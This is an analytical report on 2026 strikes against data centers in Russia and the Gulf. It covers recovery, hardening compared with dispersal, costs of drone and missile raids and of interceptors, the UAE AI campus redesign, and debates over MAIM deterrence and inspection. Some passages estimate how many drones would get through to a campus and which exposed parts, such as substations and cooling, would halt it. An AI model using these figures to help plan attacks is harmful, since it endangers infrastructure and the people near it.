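Both sides in the war had reasons to slant their accounts. After the first strike, Yandex acknowledged a power outage at one facility but did not publicly link it to a drone. Within a week, OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, accused Russia of running an information operation to make the attacks seem unimportant, and took this as a sign that Russian officials were worried. In late November, a Russian regional news agency published Vetokhin (2026), *Восстановление после атак*, with a headline about how the country's IT infrastructure had passed a test of its strength. But the article's own summary calls the attacks massive and says they continued into November.

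Some Ukrainian claims also look doubtful. President Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media after the strikes because there were fewer Russian bots. Meduza cites cybersecurity experts who put Russian bot traffic at 49 percent of its usual level, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed that it had fallen.

The most important dispute for AI is over the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its models. All three were in data centers that Ukraine hit, two of them reportedly in Sasovo. They run on Nvidia A100s, the chip generation before the H100, and American export controls make the chips hard for Russia to replace. On October 16, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI for this reason. A week later, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) took a similar view.

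On October 26, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations. *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (The Moscow Times, 2026) quotes the company as saying the machines would continue training language models once back online. In mid-November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration*, still described them as damaged.

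Yandex's statement is probably more reliable than the earlier reports, though the company is its only source and has an obvious interest in reassuring investors and customers. Yandex admitted other embarrassing losses at about the same time, and the earlier reports seem to have inferred the damage from the machines' location. If the statement is true, the strikes destroyed few or none of Russia's scarcest AI chips. They still put the supercomputers out of use for at least two and a half weeks.

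### Copying data and replacing hardware

Yandex recovered most of its data within weeks. On November 10 it said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in Yandex Cloud. The other 2.84 percent could not be recovered, because the strikes had destroyed the equipment and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the company's figures for 2025. Customers who had used Yandex's cloud backup tools lost nothing. By December 2, users of its file storage service, Yandex Disk, had regained access to 99.99 percent of their files, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

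In both wars, nobody had copied the lost data to a safe place. A frontier developer can avoid this kind of loss much more cheaply than a cloud provider can. Its model weights take up a few terabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of what Yandex's customers lost, so storing a spare copy costs almost nothing apart from the expense of guarding it. The developer can also cheaply protect a training run in progress by regularly saving its state at a second site. After a strike, it would then lose only the work done since the last save and the time it takes to find other chips.

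Finding those chips would be much harder. Meduza reports that experts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected replacing Yandex's damaged equipment to take about six months. Sanctions are part of the problem. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service (SZRU) had claimed in April, in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026), that Russia could no longer promptly replace even worn-out batteries, generators and cooling systems. That claim comes from a party to the war and mainly concerns small, aging sites, but a damaged data center also needs such parts before its surviving servers can run.

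AWS faces no such sanctions, and Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, but after six months AWS still hadn't finished replacing the damaged equipment. This is weak evidence about how fast a rich company can rebuild, because Iran struck Bahrain again in July and was still threatening Gulf data centers in October. Any operator might hesitate to install new servers under those conditions.

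AWS's customers could move because AWS had room for them in other regions. The UAE and Bahrain are two of more than thirty AWS regions, and probably account for a small share of its capacity. A frontier developer that lost its main campus would be in a much worse position. If OpenAI lost Stargate Abilene, it would have to find the equivalent of about a million H100s. Justin Copie, the head of a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce AI computing capacity already is.

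The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the strikes had little effect on the global AI race because Russia was already years behind. No frontier developer has yet lost a large campus, so estimates of recovery time have to rely on construction times and chip supply.

If Yandex's account is right, chips can survive a strike that shuts down their building, and the operator can then move them. Yandex relocated three supercomputers in less than three weeks. Moving hundreds of thousands of chips would take far longer, and the company would need another building with enough power and cooling to run them. Building spare electrical and cooling capacity at a second site could therefore reduce the loss from a strike, even if the company can't afford spare chips to put there.

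### How the operators changed their layouts

Yandex responded to the strikes by dispersing its cloud computing over new, independent sites in several Russian regions, and it now turns on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). It is also moving its supercomputers to different sites, according to Antipov's *Главные машины «Яндекса» уцелели. Теперь их срочно расселяют по разным площадкам* (2026). Iran has threatened the UAE's Stargate campus by name, and the UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for the campus, which was originally conceived as a ten-square-mile site.

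More sites and backups are a fairly clear improvement for a cloud provider. But if Yandex applied the same policy to the weights of a valuable model, it would also give thieves more copies to target, unless it encrypted them.

Yandex has also become more secretive. It had advertised the location and power capacity (more than 40 megawatts) of its planned zone near Vladimir. The zones it opened after the strikes are at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. This secrecy may work for small sites in ordinary-looking buildings, but it would be much harder for a frontier campus, which is easy to see from space.

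## Hardening one campus compared with splitting it up

After the 2026 strikes, specialists broadly agreed that data centers had become military targets, but they disagreed about what to build next. Kitson (2026) reports in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets* that Mehdi Paryavi, founder of the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, wants Europe to gather its data centers in a few heavily secured zones. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that air defenses can protect large AI sites, but still advises Gulf states not to put gigawatts of capacity in one cluster. Hardening makes serious damage to a site less likely, while splitting limits how much one successful attack can destroy. The United Arab Emirates reportedly plans to do both.

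### What each kind of hardening stops

Much of the debate is about the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that Russia also uses. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives it a range of 2,000 kilometers and a 40-kilogram explosive charge. The basic version has no camera or homing device, so it can only fly to coordinates set in advance (Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, 2026). A data center doesn't move, so an attacker has to find its coordinates only once.

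Jamming doesn't work well against such a drone. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes jammers that break the radio link between a drone and its operator, which usually makes the drone hover or fly home. These jammers don't affect a drone that follows a programmed route or trails a fiber-optic cable. Jamming satellite navigation can push a Shahed off course, but on a campus several kilometers wide, a drone that misses one hall may hit another. Lasers are still mostly in development in the United States, and a laser has to stay on its target for tens of seconds, so it could engage only a few drones a minute.

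Blast-resistant concrete can limit the damage from a small warhead, but a ballistic missile carries a much larger one. Lighter barriers are cheap. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of mesh structures at under $400,000 and considers them suitable for small, valuable targets, but a coordinated drone swarm can breach them. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* recommends stretching cables over rooftop cooling equipment and says that most such measures need no regulatory approval.

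Burying a data center is much more expensive. Underground construction costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). Assuming a gigawatt campus needs four million square feet of buildings, putting all of it underground would cost more than $8 billion. Soliman puts the total cost of a gigawatt of computing at $30–50 billion.

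Burying a campus does more to save its chips than to keep them running, because even a deep bunker leaves important equipment exposed. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a buried gigawatt campus still has to release about a gigawatt of heat at the surface. Its substations and transmission lines also stay above ground, and its fiber-optic cables have to enter somewhere. Damage to these can stop the campus, and Brookings doubts that hardening reliably protects a site against sustained drone swarms or the loss of its power supply.

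Spare power and cooling help with that second problem if the backup equipment is far enough from the main equipment that one hit can't destroy both. Full backup is hard to provide at this scale because a gigawatt of backup generation is itself a large power station.

### What an attack costs each side

Attacking a gigawatt campus with 100 Shaheds would cost $3.5 million at the CSIS figure of $35,000 per drone. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000. Phenomenal World (2026) questions how analysts arrive at such prices, but even at five times the CSIS figure, the attack would cost only $17.5 million.

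According to figures Soliman cites, 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran launched in the war up to May 6 hit something. That is just under 5%, so about five of the 100 drones would get through if the campus's defenses did equally well. The true share may be higher. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down drone damage.

Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that American protocol is to fire at least two missiles at each target. If the defender follows this rule with every kind of interceptor, it needs 200. The National (2026) gives the price of the Sting, a small Ukrainian interceptor drone, and DroneXL (2026) the price of the Merops, a larger one. Army Recognition cites an estimate of about $4 million for the missile used by Patriot, the US Army's standard air defense system.

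| Interceptor | Price of one | Price of 200 | Compared with the $3.5 million raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting drone | $2,100 | $420,000 | about one eighth |
| Merops drone | $15,000 | $3 million | slightly less |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $800 million | about 230 times as much |

Comparing the price of interceptors with the price of drones leaves out the value of the campus. A missile expert at the defense intelligence company Janes told The National that the interceptor's price matters less than the cost of what the drone would otherwise destroy. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, the chips, buildings and power equipment for every 100 kilowatts of computing cost $3–5 million. One rack of AI chips can use that much power, according to the Modern War Institute. A drone that wrecked one rack and its share of the supporting equipment would therefore cause damage roughly equal to the cost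 of the whole raid.

If a $40 billion campus lasts five years, each idle day also wastes about $22 million. On these figures, firing $8 million worth of Patriot missiles at a $35,000 drone makes sense when the alternative is losing the campus's main substation.

A more serious problem is that the defender may run out of missiles. Outside the Beltway's *The Logistics of Massive Air Defense* cites an early tally of the war by Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, in which the UAE shot down 506 of the 541 drones fired at it. Using two Patriot missiles on each of those 506 would have taken 1,012, and Army Recognition reports that the manufacturer delivered only 620 in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the United States used almost half of its Patriots and half of its larger THAAD interceptors in the Iran war. CSIS expected restocking to take one to four years.

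Interceptor drones ease the shortage. DroneXL credits them with 70% of the record 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine shot down in January 2026, and the UAE and Qatar have sought to buy 7,000 of them. But interceptor drones are too slow to stop ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) notes that cheap drones let an attacker save its better missiles for select targets, and a campus worth tens of billions of dollars would probably be one of those targets. About 7% of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran launched up to May 6 hit something. At that rate, an attacker who fired 20 at a campus would have about a three in four chance of hitting it at least once. Grieco prices such missiles at $1–2 million each, so the salvo would cost $20–40 million.

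These averages probably overstate how well a single campus could be defended, because they combine raids of many sizes on many targets. Every defensive system can engage only a limited number of drones at once, and the Congressional Budget Office concludes that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most complete defense it studied. Having one large target helps an attacker who tries this, because every drone that gets through lands near something expensive.

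### Guarding one area or five

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a layered defense against small drones, with radars, jammers and interceptors, costs $74 million to install around a military base five miles square. Support costs another $5 million a year, and the equipment needs replacing every four or five years. The estimate covers drones up to about ten feet long, which excludes the Shahed, at about eleven feet.

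The Congressional Budget Office assumes that the cost of protection rises in proportion to the number of sites, because each site needs its own equipment. Protecting a gigawatt on one campus would cost $74 million, and protecting the same gigawatt at five distant sites would cost $370 million. Even the larger sum is less than 1% of a $40 billion investment, so the cost of this kind of protection is a weak reason to concentrate.

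Defense against missiles is a much stronger one. Army Recognition puts the price of a new Patriot battery at more than $1 billion. One battery would add at least 2.5% to the cost of the $40 billion campus, and five would add at least 12.5%, if that many were available. Companies don't normally budget for security on this scale. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* quotes a security consultant who puts advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs, which Forbes takes to be about $12 million per megawatt for land, power and buildings. For a gigawatt, that is at most $600 million, enough to buy eight of the small-drone defenses but not a Patriot battery.

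A government would have to provide most of the air defense. Forbes reports that in the United States only selected government agencies may jam or shoot down drones, so an American developer can buy sensors and barriers but can't legally use interceptors.

Soliman writes that Gulf governments could build air defenses dedicated to each data center cluster, or protect data centers through the same national system that covers cities and military bases. Covering a whole country is usually harder and can cost more, and a thinly spread national system may let too many weapons through. But small sites are less likely to get their own defenses. A government might well give an air defense battery to a five-gigawatt campus, but it is unlikely to give one to every 50-megawatt building.

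Splitting a campus still makes an attack less effective. Suppose an attacker has 100 drones, each with just under a 5% chance of getting through. If all of them go to one campus, there is a 99% chance of at least one hit. If 20 go to each of five smaller sites, each site has a 63% chance of being hit. If one hit is enough to shut a site down, the attacker almost certainly stops the single campus, but on average stops only about three of the five smaller sites. This advantage depends on how well the government defends the smaller sites. If each drone had a 22% chance of getting through there, each site would be as likely to shut down as the single campus.

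A large campus has many cooling units and usually several power feeds, so assuming that one hit stops everything is too pessimistic. An operator can get some of the benefit of splitting up on one campus by giving each building its own power and cooling. Separate sites protect better against this, since an attacker can't stop all of them by hitting one shared transmission line, but the owner then has more substations, water supplies and fiber routes to guard. Each extra site that runs the model also gives thieves another place to try to steal it.

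A developer could take a middle course between one campus and a nationwide network by putting several buildings miles apart under the same air defenses. The Congressional Budget Office finds that the interceptors in its most complete defense could cover 557 square miles under ideal conditions, an area about 24 miles across. A Patriot can reach a drone up to about 27 miles away, according to the Oman Observer. Each building would still need its own fence and guards, and Forbes reports that fencing, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5–20 million even at smaller facilities. An attack that overwhelmed the shared defenses would expose all the buildings at once.

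### Whether a gigawatt site can be hidden

The location of Stargate UAE, the first part of the country's planned AI campus, was supposed to be secret. In April 2026, less than a year after the project was announced, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already attacked it.

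Burial wouldn't have kept the site secret for long. Building a campus of this size takes years of visible earthworks, and once it is running, its cooling equipment shows up in infrared satellite images. The power lines also lead to it. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) used satellite pictures to check that construction was continuing during the war.

Keeping locations secret, as Yandex does for its new sites, works better for small data centers. The Modern War Institute says a traditional data center might use about 20 megawatts, so a developer would need fifty of that size to hide a gigawatt of capacity. Even these would stand out somewhat, because AI equipment needs more cooling than ordinary servers. Secrecy about location therefore supports only extreme dispersal.

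### The UAE's redesign

President Trump and Emirati leaders announced the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025, planning for it to cover ten square miles of Abu Dhabi and eventually use five gigawatts. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Times of Israel reported at the time that its first stage would probably contain 100,000 Nvidia chips.

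Emirati officials began reviewing the plan soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors, according to the Reuters report of September 11, 2026. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the matter, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Two people said the first phase would go ahead at its existing site, with changes to protect it from air attack, and the later phases would probably go to other locations.

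Officials were also considering putting some facilities underground. They might place the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the north and northeast have mountains. Three sources said the new design included interceptors for drones and missiles, along with jamming equipment. Another source expected blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

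The UAE is reportedly combining the two approaches. It would keep the first gigawatt at one hardened site, spread the other four across other sites, and harden some of those too. An attack on the original site could then destroy at most a fifth of the planned capacity.

As with Yandex's sites in Russia, spreading data centers across the UAE won't put any of them out of the attacker's range. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance cites estimates of the Shahed's range that start at 1,000 kilometers, which is enough to reach the whole country from Iran.

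G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review to meet security standards. This is consistent with the report, whose sources also expected the first phase to continue. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. Three days later, Warner (2026) summarized the proposals in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* and described them as still under consideration. No final plan appears to have become public since.

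### How insurers, investors and developers responded

Ordinary insurance policies typically exclude war, a data center specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher told Forbes. Developers can buy separate war insurance, which the Just Security article assumes costs 0.5% of a project's capital cost each year. For the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi, that would be $150 million a year.

They combine this premium with a six-month delay and a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment. On those assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The delay matters because the UAE had only a small lead in building speed. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took an average of about 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States.

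Some analysts would therefore move the work elsewhere. One told The Next Web that future facilities would have to be hardened, possibly put underground, or built outside the country. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman disputes the case for relocation and rejects the idea that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. His argument relies heavily on interception rates, which are good evidence that most attacks on a site would fail but weaker evidence that a campus could withstand a determined raid.

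Investors mostly stayed. The asset manager Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund a week after the first strikes on Amazon, according to MEPEI, and the UAE government said there was "no change" to its investment priorities. Several people in the industry told Forbes in the spring that they had seen no cancellations. Soliman notes that Gulf governments often supply the capital for these projects, which leaves American companies with less to lose. QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026) predicts that future AI deals in the region will increasingly come with security guarantees and defense cooperation. Such deals would help pay for hardening by leaving the most expensive part to governments.

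The large American cloud companies have been quieter, and Soliman says some were waiting to see how the war developed. OpenAI said in September that it was making good progress in the UAE. But The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that the company has pulled back from other international Stargate sites, and that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer uses the Stargate name. The change may be unrelated to Iran's threats, since OpenAI had also dropped the brand from newer projects.

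## How the layout affects a rival's decision to attack or to make agreements

A state that fears a rival's AI program can attack it or negotiate limits on it. Both are easier when the rival keeps its computing at a few large sites, because an attacker has fewer targets to hit and inspectors have fewer buildings to watch. Some strategists therefore want data centers to stay easy to attack, while others think easy targets make war more likely.

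### The argument for leaving data centers vulnerable

The best-known case for vulnerability comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger them all. Rivals would suffer either way, so they would sabotage any project that seemed to be getting close. If every state expects such sabotage, none should dare to race ahead. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

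The threat works only if sabotage is feasible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that it is feasible, partly because frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable" to each other, and they advise states against any hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

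Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists policies for people who favor MAIM, drawn mainly from the original MAIM paper. One is to build data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to start a war. Another is not to pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, which is the opposite of what the SL5 task force wants. The advice on remoteness doesn't address how many sites to build, which matters at least as much as location to whether sabotage would work.

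### How the layout changes the decision to strike

Suppose a rival puts the chance that a project is about to succeed at r, and success would cost the rival L. A strike would stop the project with probability s and cost the rival C, including any retaliation. Striking is worthwhile if r × s × L is greater than C, so the rival strikes once r exceeds

C / (s × L)

With L set at 100 and invented values for the rest, the thresholds look like this:

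| Situation | Chance a strike works (s) | Cost of striking (C) | Rival strikes if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus near a city | 90% | 20 | 22% |
| One remote campus | 90% | 10 | 11% |
| Many sites | 30% | 20 | 67% |
| Many sites, war already under way | 30% | 5 | 17% |

A low threshold for attacking makes the rival's threat credible, which gives the project's owner a reason to hold back, but it also means the rival may attack on weak evidence. Moving a campus to the desert makes the threat more credible because an attack there would kill fewer people. For the same reason, it makes a mistaken attack more likely, though less deadly.

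The last row matters because AI projects can become targets in a war that started over something else. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), using a war over Taiwan as the example. The strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia also happened in wars of this kind. A state already at war has accepted many of the consequences of escalation, so dispersal does less to discourage it from attacking data centers.

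The formula leaves out what the owner does, and MAIM depends on the owner backing down before anyone attacks. Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, the estimates are a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%.

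The layout has little bearing on the first claim but affects the other two. Delaney notes that the United States might keep racing if it could use hardened underground data centers or distributed training, which spreads one training run over several sites. If a dispersed layout halved the third estimate, the total would fall to about 13%.

### Whether sabotage would work today

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible even now, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind an attack on one dangerous project, which would take far fewer strikes. Both points fit the figures in the first section. Destroying the five largest sites would leave more than 70% of the capacity Epoch AI tracks, but losing a single campus could interrupt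 one developer's biggest training run. The length of the interruption would depend on whether the developer could get chips elsewhere, perhaps with its government's help.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can resume a training run from its last good save, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Hardware spread over several owners and designs would be even harder to disable. In the few war games the essay describes, the two sides slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but neither stopped the other.

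Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone. An owner that has to harden its sites against attack has less to spend on research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods may steer it toward safer ones. This claim is weaker than the original but easier to defend.

The present concentration may also be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. Rivals relying on MAIM would then lose their most convenient targets.

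### When only drastic attacks are left

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate in steps, so that each state has a chance to back down. Delaney's list of possible steps runs from cyberattacks, through covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, to conventional missiles and then nuclear weapons. Protecting a site against milder attacks doesn't necessarily protect it against more severe ones. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

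A single campus built to SL5 comes close to that situation, since a rival would find it hard to hack or infiltrate but would know exactly where it was. Conventional missiles are also easy to mistake for nuclear ones. Delaney notes that China apparently can't fire its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear.

Dispersal can also leave a rival with only extreme options. If there are too many sites to hit with ordinary missiles, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could still damage power grids and electronics across the United States, so spreading data centers over more states would offer little protection. Delaney considers this kind of attack the least likely, but thinks it could set AI back by years.

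Better protection against theft may give a rival more reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy the results. In that case, it would want spies inside American AI projects and would gain nothing by wrecking them. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals and stealing their best models. In the earlier formulas, lowering p, the chance of theft, could raise q, the chance of destruction. Weights still need guarding because criminals could steal them too, but a developer can't treat the two risks as separate when a state is behind both.

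### The dispute over stability

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to disarm the other with a first strike. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, also compares MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, which has a clearer red line and more reliable retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM was never meant to work through retaliation. They say states would disrupt a project because it threatened them, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear program, and that the prospect of disruption can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible. That is a fair answer to Wildeford and Delaney, but in giving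 it they concede Mazarr's point that MAIM depends on preemption. They argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to strike first anyway, and that MAIM would at least add warnings and negotiation.

It is also hard to judge from abroad r, the chance that a project is about to succeed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal activity for one and attack needlessly. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at AI systems that do AI research entirely on their own. They say that most projections give rivals months or years to respond after a project crosses it, and that a somewhat vague red line can still deter.

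MIRI considers that red line too late and the plan circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but would need the threat to get the inspections. MIRI suggests earlier limits that are easier to monitor, such as one on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing in data centers. Under the second limit, building a giant campus would itself cross the red line. That limit might work at first, since such a campus is easy to see from space, but it would give companies a strong incentive to disperse their computing.

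Mazarr proposes the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and each would make an attack futile by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. The disagreement with MAIM is largely about how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. If one project could suddenly get far ahead of all the others, L would be enormous and even a well-dispersed program might be worth attacking.

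Resilience has its own risks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate. Construction that lowers s could therefore also raise r. Dispersal also takes years, and a rival that saw it under way might strike before it was finished. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI progress, which would be harder if China also hid and dispersed its data centers.

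### The Maryland and Sandia model

A rival can also attack an AI program without physically attacking its data centers. Clancy and Naugle, of the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, model two states that each build up AI resources and try to degrade the other's. These resources are AI chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers. A shortage of any one limits growth, and some take longer to replace than others. Besides bombing, the methods of attack include cyberattacks, economic pressure and propaganda that stirs up existing local opposition to data centers.

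The model rests on three assumptions, which Clancy and Naugle acknowledge are open to debate:

- One broad category, agentic AI (systems that pursue complex goals on their own), covers all earlier kinds.
- As this AI improves over successive generations, it becomes an instrument of national power that states compete over.
- That competition may lead states to use diplomatic, economic and military means to control who has access to AI.

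The model is qualitative. It consists of cause-and-effect diagrams, and the simulation that would quantify them is still to come. Some of the values prepared for the simulation are assumptions, including the figure of five frontier models needed to reach each new generation of AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The model therefore can't predict whether a state would attack or how much an attack would achieve.

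The model also barely addresses layout directly, because it measures a state's AI capacity by total computing power, regardless of where the chips are. But its list of resources is useful for checking claims about the benefits of dispersal, since fifty sites may still depend on the same chip suppliers and small pool of engineers. The model's symmetry is also relevant, because a state with concentrated data centers has a lot to lose if its rival strikes back. A state that disperses while its rival doesn't may therefore feel freer to attack.

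### What inspectors need

If states agreed to limit AI instead, each would want to check that the others were complying. Some limits might apply to how a finished model is used, such as a rule that it run only under agreed safety measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes confining a model's weights to very few data centers so that limits of this kind can be checked. The barriers that stop thieves would also stop the owner from secretly running the model elsewhere.

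With dispersed data centers, inspectors would need the same access and confidence at every site that holds a readable copy. Like secrecy, this kind of monitoring fails if it fails at even one site, because the owner could do all its forbidden work there.

Limits on training are harder to check because there are no finished weights to confine. Inspectors would have to know where the AI chips were and what they were doing. They could count chips and install cameras, or estimate the chips' locations from how quickly they answered signals from known servers. Data centers would also keep records of their computations, and inspectors could rerun some of those computations on computers that both sides trusted. Inspectors would try to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few to hide a large training run.

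Without an agreement, the largest training runs would probably take place in a few large data centers. A ban would encourage cheats to spread a run over many small ones, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Stargate Abilene's roughly one million H100 equivalents would fill about 200 such sites. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers.

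Limiting the data links between groups of chips could ease the burden. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow link to the outside could answer users' requests but couldn't usefully join a distributed training run. Someone would still have to verify the limits at every site, and most of the methods in the report need years of development.

Governments that don't want foreign inspectors near their best models might refuse inspections even if there were only a few sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined that inspections would expose military and economic secrets. They would rather have leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognizable. Keeping military work apart from civilian work would probably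 matter more for this than the number of sites.

### Survival or inspection

A data center can be open to inspection without being vulnerable to attack. For example, inspectors could live at a buried campus that no ordinary missile would destroy. Mazarr might accept that arrangement, since it would remove the temptation to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that it lacks enforcement, because the host government could expel the inspectors and continue its work. Inspection also creates a risk for owners who rely on secrecy, since a rival could use the inspectors' complete list of sites to choose targets if the agreement broke down.

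The best layout depends on whether an owner wants its data centers to survive an attack or to be open to inspection, and none of these arguments settles which it should want. An owner that mainly wants them to survive would disperse and harden them, and might keep some locations secret. An owner that wants a verifiable agreement would gather its most capable models at a few declared sites and, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, leave those sites exposed. In the United States, private companies own most of the data centers, while everyone would benefit from a stable balance. A company has little reason to leave a $40 billion campus exposed for the sake of deterrence, so a government that wanted it exposed would probably have to limit how much the company could protect it.

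## Grid failures, fires and natural disasters

The earlier formulas for independent losses fit accidents much better than they fit war. An attacker can look for a developer's weakest site or strike several on the same day, whereas nobody chooses where a fire or storm hits, and accidents at distant sites mostly happen at different times. The formulas still fail when one hazard covers two sites at once, and hazards range in extent from a single room to half a continent.

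### How far apart sites must be

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has unusually specific rules on this. BSI's *Kriterien für die Standortwahl von Rechenzentren* (2019) is mainly for data centers that can be out of service for no more than about an hour a year. For sites that back each other up, it recommends these separations:

| Hazard | Separation |
|---|---|
| Authorities closing off an area, for example after a chemical spill or the discovery of a wartime bomb | About 5 km |
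| Traffic jams and other disruption around the closed area | 10–15 km |
| River flood | Different river systems, unless the extra site is at least 5 m above the highest flood since 1960 |
| Disaster covering a whole region | About 200 km, and never less than 100 km |
| Damage to the high-voltage grid | Different segments of the transmission network |

BSI bases the 5 km figure on emergencies in which the authorities clear everything within 1.5 km, and roughly triples that radius for safety. The 200 km figure reflects both the extent of past disasters, such as the 2013 floods on the Elbe and the Danube, and Germany's limited size. BSI also wants the staff of distant sites to eat food from different kitchens.

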